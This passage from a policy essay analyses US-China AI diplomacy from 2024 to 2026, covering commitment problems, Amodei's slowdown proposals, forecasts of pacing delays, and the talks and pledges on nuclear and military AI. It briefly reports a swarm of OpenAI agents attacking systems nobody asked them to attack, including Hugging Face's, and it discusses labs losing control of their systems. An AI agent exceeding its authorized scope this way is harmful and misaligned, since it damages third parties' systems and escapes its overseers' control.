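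The United States could start on some measures without a technical breakthrough. Besides diplomacy, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also look at changes inside the government, including changes to who works on these systems, the internal rules for using them, how secret programmes are run and who has the power to go to war. More speculative ideas, such as escrow, depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

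#### Why the promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest acknowledge two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the United States makes the promise while other countries can still hurt it, but the promise matters only if AI later leaves them unable to. An aggressive government could behave well until it had overwhelming power, and then break its word. The promise would rule this out only if such a government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain by dominating the world.

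Fear of damaging its reputation is unlikely to be enough to make America keep its promises. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a country that had been overpowered might not get the chance. Money is a weak guarantee too, because a sum that looks huge today could be trivial after AI had made the economy much larger.

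The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change. Chinese leaders could believe what an American president said and still worry about the president's successor, or about what the same president would want once the United States was close to dominance. Trump's order to rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a recent example of such a change.

#### How much reassurance is enough

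The task is easier if China is already uncertain about the threat. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Suppose they put the first two chances at 50 percent each and the third at 40 percent. Multiplied together, these make the overall danger 10 percent. If Chinese leaders would risk a preventive war only when the danger was above 8 percent, the United States would only need to lower the third figure from 40 to 30 percent, which would bring the overall danger down to 7.5 percent.

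The promise may not have to last forever either. If China expects to catch up within a few years, it needs to believe the promise only until then.

These are good reasons to try, and Patell and Guest claim no more than that. They leave several problems open, including the fact that companies rather than the government build the most powerful American models. They think this matters less than it seems, partly because the Pentagon already buys from those companies and partly because foreign governments may assume close ties whether or not they exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. So a presidential promise might have to cover firms that the president does not fully control.

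The promise also does not protect against accidents. A Chinese leader who fully trusted American intentions could still fear that an American laboratory would lose control of its system. Because the United States would keep developing AI at full speed, China could not safely slow down, although it would have somewhat less to lose by coming second. The promise is therefore more useful for preventing a war over AI than for preventing a race, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy of threatening to sabotage Chinese projects.

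### When a company slows down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Two months later, Amodei took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

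Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage.

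Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

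#### What Amodei says about China

As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, Amodei's view is that the democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would take safety risks that American companies avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

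Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, finds the military part of this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country whose models score higher on tests still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a small lead in models would bring military domination. Bauschard is less fair in saying that Amodei forgets the risk of losing control of AI when he turns to China. Amodei mentions that risk first, and discusses domination only for the case in which China avoids it.

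A bigger difficulty is that the lead Amodei describes is too short for the slowdown he wants. He wants an extra year or two, but in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and estimates based on open-weight models are mostly lower. So by his own rule, the democracies can't gain that much time by slowing down on their own. They would have to lengthen the lead first, or get China to slow down as well.

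Lengthening the lead is also dangerous. Bauschard warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American advantage as "a closing window", and Schmidt and his co-authors expect sabotage in that situation.

#### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

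The delay is much smaller when measured by its effect on the technology. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group modelled the delay as setting back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic had not stopped its research, so its staff could keep improving methods with the models they already had and use those improvements when training began in January.

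Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He suggested a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated the effect of such waits if they applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how long a wait would delay superintelligence.

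| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The wait does more than the pretraining delay because it applies to each new model. Its effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. All these figures come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland also stresses that the ranges around the medians are wide.

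Others found the offer almost insulting. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he raised the lower speed to 85.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to companies regulating their own speed at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leader has an interest in a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. But a delay that only the leader accepts gives its competitors a chance to catch up, so the six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the September essay.

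#### Could a lone pause change Beijing's mind?

The delay itself gives a Chinese planner almost no reason to slow down. It postponed the danger by days and did not oblige Anthropic's American competitors to do anything. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown. OpenAI had also just delayed a model to strengthen its safeguards. Even so, a Chinese government that wanted to match this restraint would have had trouble identifying what to match.

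A company could have more influence by showing that it believes its own warnings. To a government that doubts the danger, evidence that it is real matters more than evidence of restraint. A firm that gives up six weeks in the lead of a close race provides a little of that evidence, and the lost time is the kind of sunk cost that Patell and Guest describe.

Officials in Beijing read Amodei's September essay differently. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, argued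 that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". These responses resemble the reaction to AlphaGo. If Beijing sees Anthropic as part of the American state, it will judge the company's pause together with American chip controls, both of which Amodei asked for in the essay.

China's complaint has some substance. Under Amodei's rule, the United States slows down only as far as it can without losing first place, so China would be agreeing to stay second. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that makes second place permanent, so Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

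Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while negotiators try very hard for a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win.

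A pause of that kind would be a far stronger signal, because the United States would be giving up a lead it could not easily regain. It might also slow China somewhat even if Beijing ignored the signal, to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models. But no company can order such a pause; Anthropic can stop only itself, and Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A single firm can probably do no more than make it easier for Washington to impose the same delay on all American companies, which would at least give China something to respond to.

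## The talks and pledges of 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials began talks on AI in May 2024. By December 2026 their governments had jointly affirmed one pledge, on nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an emergency channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described another pledge, on military AI in general, but China does not appear to have confirmed it.

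### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in private in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The officials did not agree on any limits, and they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

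Biden and Xi achieved a more lasting result in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments recorded the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it. They also called for prudence in developing military AI, but in such general terms that it is hard to see how either country could break the promise.

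The nuclear pledge limits how the two countries use AI, but not what they can build. Either military could still put AI into its early-warning systems or use it to draw up a list of targets. A president who had ten minutes to respond, and knew only what a computer had reported, would formally control the decision but have little chance to question the report. Outsiders also cannot check whether a country is keeping the pledge, because launch procedures are among a government's most secret information.

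The pledge was a small step for the United States, since the Biden administration had already made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It was a bigger step for China, whose experts had hesitated over such a promise in the unofficial talks that the 2021 commission described. Even an unverifiable promise can help when each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. That may well be true here, because few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval.

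### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) states that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Arms control specialists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that no nuclear power would gain by striking first or building more weapons, but Chinese officials apply the term to the whole US-China relationship, including trade and Taiwan.

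In September, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained what his government took the phrase to mean. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang said fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He also listed respect, which had not been in the White House's wording in May. He said respect covered each side's "core interests", which for Beijing include Taiwan.

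American officials have accepted the phrase "strategic stability", but their policy on chips is hard to reconcile with Wang's explanation of it. When the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, it wanted the largest lead it could get, and it has tightened some of the rules since. The two governments have agreed only on the phrase. If both had meant by it what Wang said, they would have agreed to something close to a limit on the race itself.

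Analysts disagreed about what the summit had achieved. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and judged that strategic competition was unchanged. In CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), analysts thought Xi wanted to buy time by prolonging the trade truce and heading off new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University was more positive, arguing that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

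These readings can all be right. A country short of advanced chips gains from a truce whatever it plans to do about AI, so China's wish for time does not show whether it is sincere about safety.

The most concrete result for AI was the protocol Bessent promised, meant to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on science and technology ties, described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as "uncertain".

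### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in the United States for a state visit. They agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, including an emergency hotline. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months") reports that Bessent hoped to start work on protocols for the main dangers, such as attacks by non-state actors and AI agents that escape control.

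According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

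*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's own fact sheet, which included the same dialogue and channel under different names. According to the White House, the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so the talks became the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese ministry mentioned no such agreement and wrote "AI" throughout.

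The two governments had agreed to exchange views on AI in general, but the difference could lead an American reader to think they had begun negotiating over whether to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

#### What the incident channel could do

The channel is the more practical of the two results. Bessent mentioned the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face and blamed OpenAI's management for the attack. He also said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

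If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and would have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. They could learn from a quick message that the attack was an accident, which machines the agents were using and how to block them.

China's engineers could check the technical details against what they saw on the bank's network, but not the claim that the attack was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack might use the channel to lie. Still, the claim would be easier to believe if the information helped to stop the attack.

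Warnings could also show over time whether each side was being honest. An American official who reported the swarm would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its system and giving Beijing some idea of what that system could do. Because such admissions are embarrassing, they are better evidence of good faith than a promise that requires no sacrifice. Silence is harder to interpret, because if an accident stays inside a laboratory's own network, the other country will probably never learn that nobody reported it.

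Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it is also not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. If the threshold for reporting is high, officials may spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about whether it qualifies, and if it is low, they may stop paying attention to the warnings.

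The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum isn't specific to AI, but it could help if a drone fired on a foreign ship without orders. Both sides would still have to be willing to talk, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary.

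### Shenzhen, November 2026

The incident channel was still unfinished in November. Shortly before Trump's trip to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at APEC in Shenzhen") adds that he also hoped to exchange norms for testing large models.

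Exchanging testing norms would be a modest step towards verification. If both countries tested for the same dangerous abilities in the same way, each could understand the other's results, though it would still have to trust that they were real.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they were conspicuously friendly, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres.

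#### Bessent's account

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, after returning home. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing it in three very different ways.

He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Neither government is likely to have meant to give those up.

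He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This statement is narrower, but he did not define "major". A commander whose drone fired on a single patrol boat might consider the action minor, and the country that lost the crew might disagree.

Finally, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An admiral who ordered an attack would satisfy this even if a thousand drones then chose their own targets. On this reading, the understanding would barely restrict either country's drone programmes. This reading is probably the closest to what American officials meant, since they were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN that month.

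Even the narrowest version would limit a use of AI, because it would forbid a government from letting software start a war. But the other side couldn't check whether the government complied, because an attack that a general approved looks the same from outside as one that a program started by itself.

#### Beijing's account

The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words at a conference in Shanghai in July. Xinhua presents this as Xi's position and does not say that Trump agreed to it.

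Chinese officials do not appear to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version by early December. Neither government seems to have published a text, and Udinmwen found that neither had explained how the arrangement would work. By contrast, both governments had published the same commitment after the Lima meeting.

China's silence may be innocent, because summaries of summits leave things out, although Xinhua did report that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi may have assented to a general principle that Bessent then called a deal, or the Chinese government may be waiting to include the point in the action plan. Until Beijing comments, the understanding is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

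#### Did the November dialogue take place?

The second exchange on AI was due in November, and Bessent had said in September that senior officials would hold it in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"). Neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place.

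Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without publicising it, and either government could later count those conversations as the dialogue. If the two governments did miss the date, a short delay would mean little. But a regular meeting is the easiest part of the September agreement to keep, and there is no public sign yet that they have kept it.

### Declarations with other countries

Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, in the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller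 than the other two countries' arsenals, so even an undated promise is a slight change in its position.

Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute said that Beijing's priority had been to steer the meeting away from specifics (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026, *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*). That would also fit Beijing's silence about military AI, though Osman was speaking only of the three-way talks.

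Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies. The signatories promised to have AI tested by outside parties "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

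Signing would have required little of either government. Both had already agreed to warn each other about incidents, and the words "where appropriate" would have let them decide what to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so some of the most important American developers have promised to share alerts more widely than their own government has.

The United States did join nine other countries in a different declaration on AI that month. When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the meeting between Trump and Xi, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" and to drawing ideological lines in AI, Yicai reported on 16 November. So Washington has been willing to sign statements with its partners while opposing global rules, and Beijing wants rules that cover everyone. A bargain between the two countries avoids that disagreement,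 which may be why it has made more progress.

### What the agreements limit

| Outcome | What it does | Who has confirmed it | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Opened a channel, which lapsed | Both | Yes, each knew whether they met |
| Nuclear pledge, November 2024 | Limits a use | Both | No |
| "Strategic stability", May 2026 | Sets a general aim | Both, with different emphases | No, it is too vague |
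| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Opens a channel | Both | Yes, each knows whether it meets |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Opens a channel, still unfinished in November | Both | Partly, if an incident reaches the other country |
| Military crisis memorandum, promised in September 2026 | Would open a channel | Both | Yes, once it exists |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Would limit a use | Only the United States | No |

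None of these outcomes limits a capability. Neither government has agreed to train smaller models, buy fewer chips or field fewer drones. Nobody can verify compliance with the two limits on use.

#### Compared with the commission's proposals

The nuclear pledge comes closest to what the commission proposed in 2021. The commission also wanted Russia to make the pledge, but Russia was not part of the Lima statement. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to ask Russia for the same pledge.

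The commission's Strategic Security Dialogue, in which officials would have explained their military doctrines, still has no real equivalent. The memorandum on crisis communication would cover a small part of it by helping officers talk once a crisis had begun. But an American admiral would not learn from it beforehand how Chinese drones behave when a ship comes too close. The commission's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents was meant to provide that information.

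The new AI dialogue looks more like the commission's other proposal, the science and technology dialogue, because it covers benefits as well as risks. But the commission wanted the State Department to run those talks and wanted security kept separate from trade. Bessent and He instead made AI part of the trade negotiations.

The commission had good reason to want them apart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments have many disputes over tariffs and chips, and any of these could stop the AI dialogue in the same way.

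The trade channel still has advantages. Both leaders care about it, and their negotiators had held eight rounds of talks by September, while the Geneva talks had only one. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen also went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. But finance and trade officials know little about how autonomous drones work, and they can't make commitments for the military.

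### Progress or cheap talk?

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. This modest claim is plausible, since officials who already know each other and have agreed on what to report will probably handle an accident better than strangers would.

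The agreements also suggest that rivals can cooperate on some dangers while competing in everything else. Bessent said the promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government can want the best AI in the world and also want a human to decide whether to go to war, and a promise is easier to keep when it does not require a country to stop competing.

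Sceptics would reply that this is why the promises are worth so little. Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice and that nobody can enforce. No general wants software to start a war without permission, so a promise to forbid it doesn't change either military's plans. A government that meant to hand more decisions to machines would make the promise just as readily as one that didn't. Meanwhile, both countries continue to build the drones and models that cause the worry.

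The sceptics are mostly right about the Shenzhen understanding, at least until someone publishes a text. They are less persuasive about the nuclear pledge, which covers the one decision where both leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep a human in charge. It is unfair to judge the incident channel as a promise of restraint, because it is not really one. It will have been useful if either side sends an embarrassing warning in time for the other to act on it.

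Abiri, the law professor who argued that safety rules make a country stronger, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be easier to check than the nuclear pledge or the understanding on military AI. Each government could read the other's rules and see whether companies had published the required test results, although it would have to take the results partly on trust. An agreement on these requirements would also be the first between the two countries to place requirements on the companies that build the models.

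Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Lawder and Chiacu expect the unfinished business there to include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
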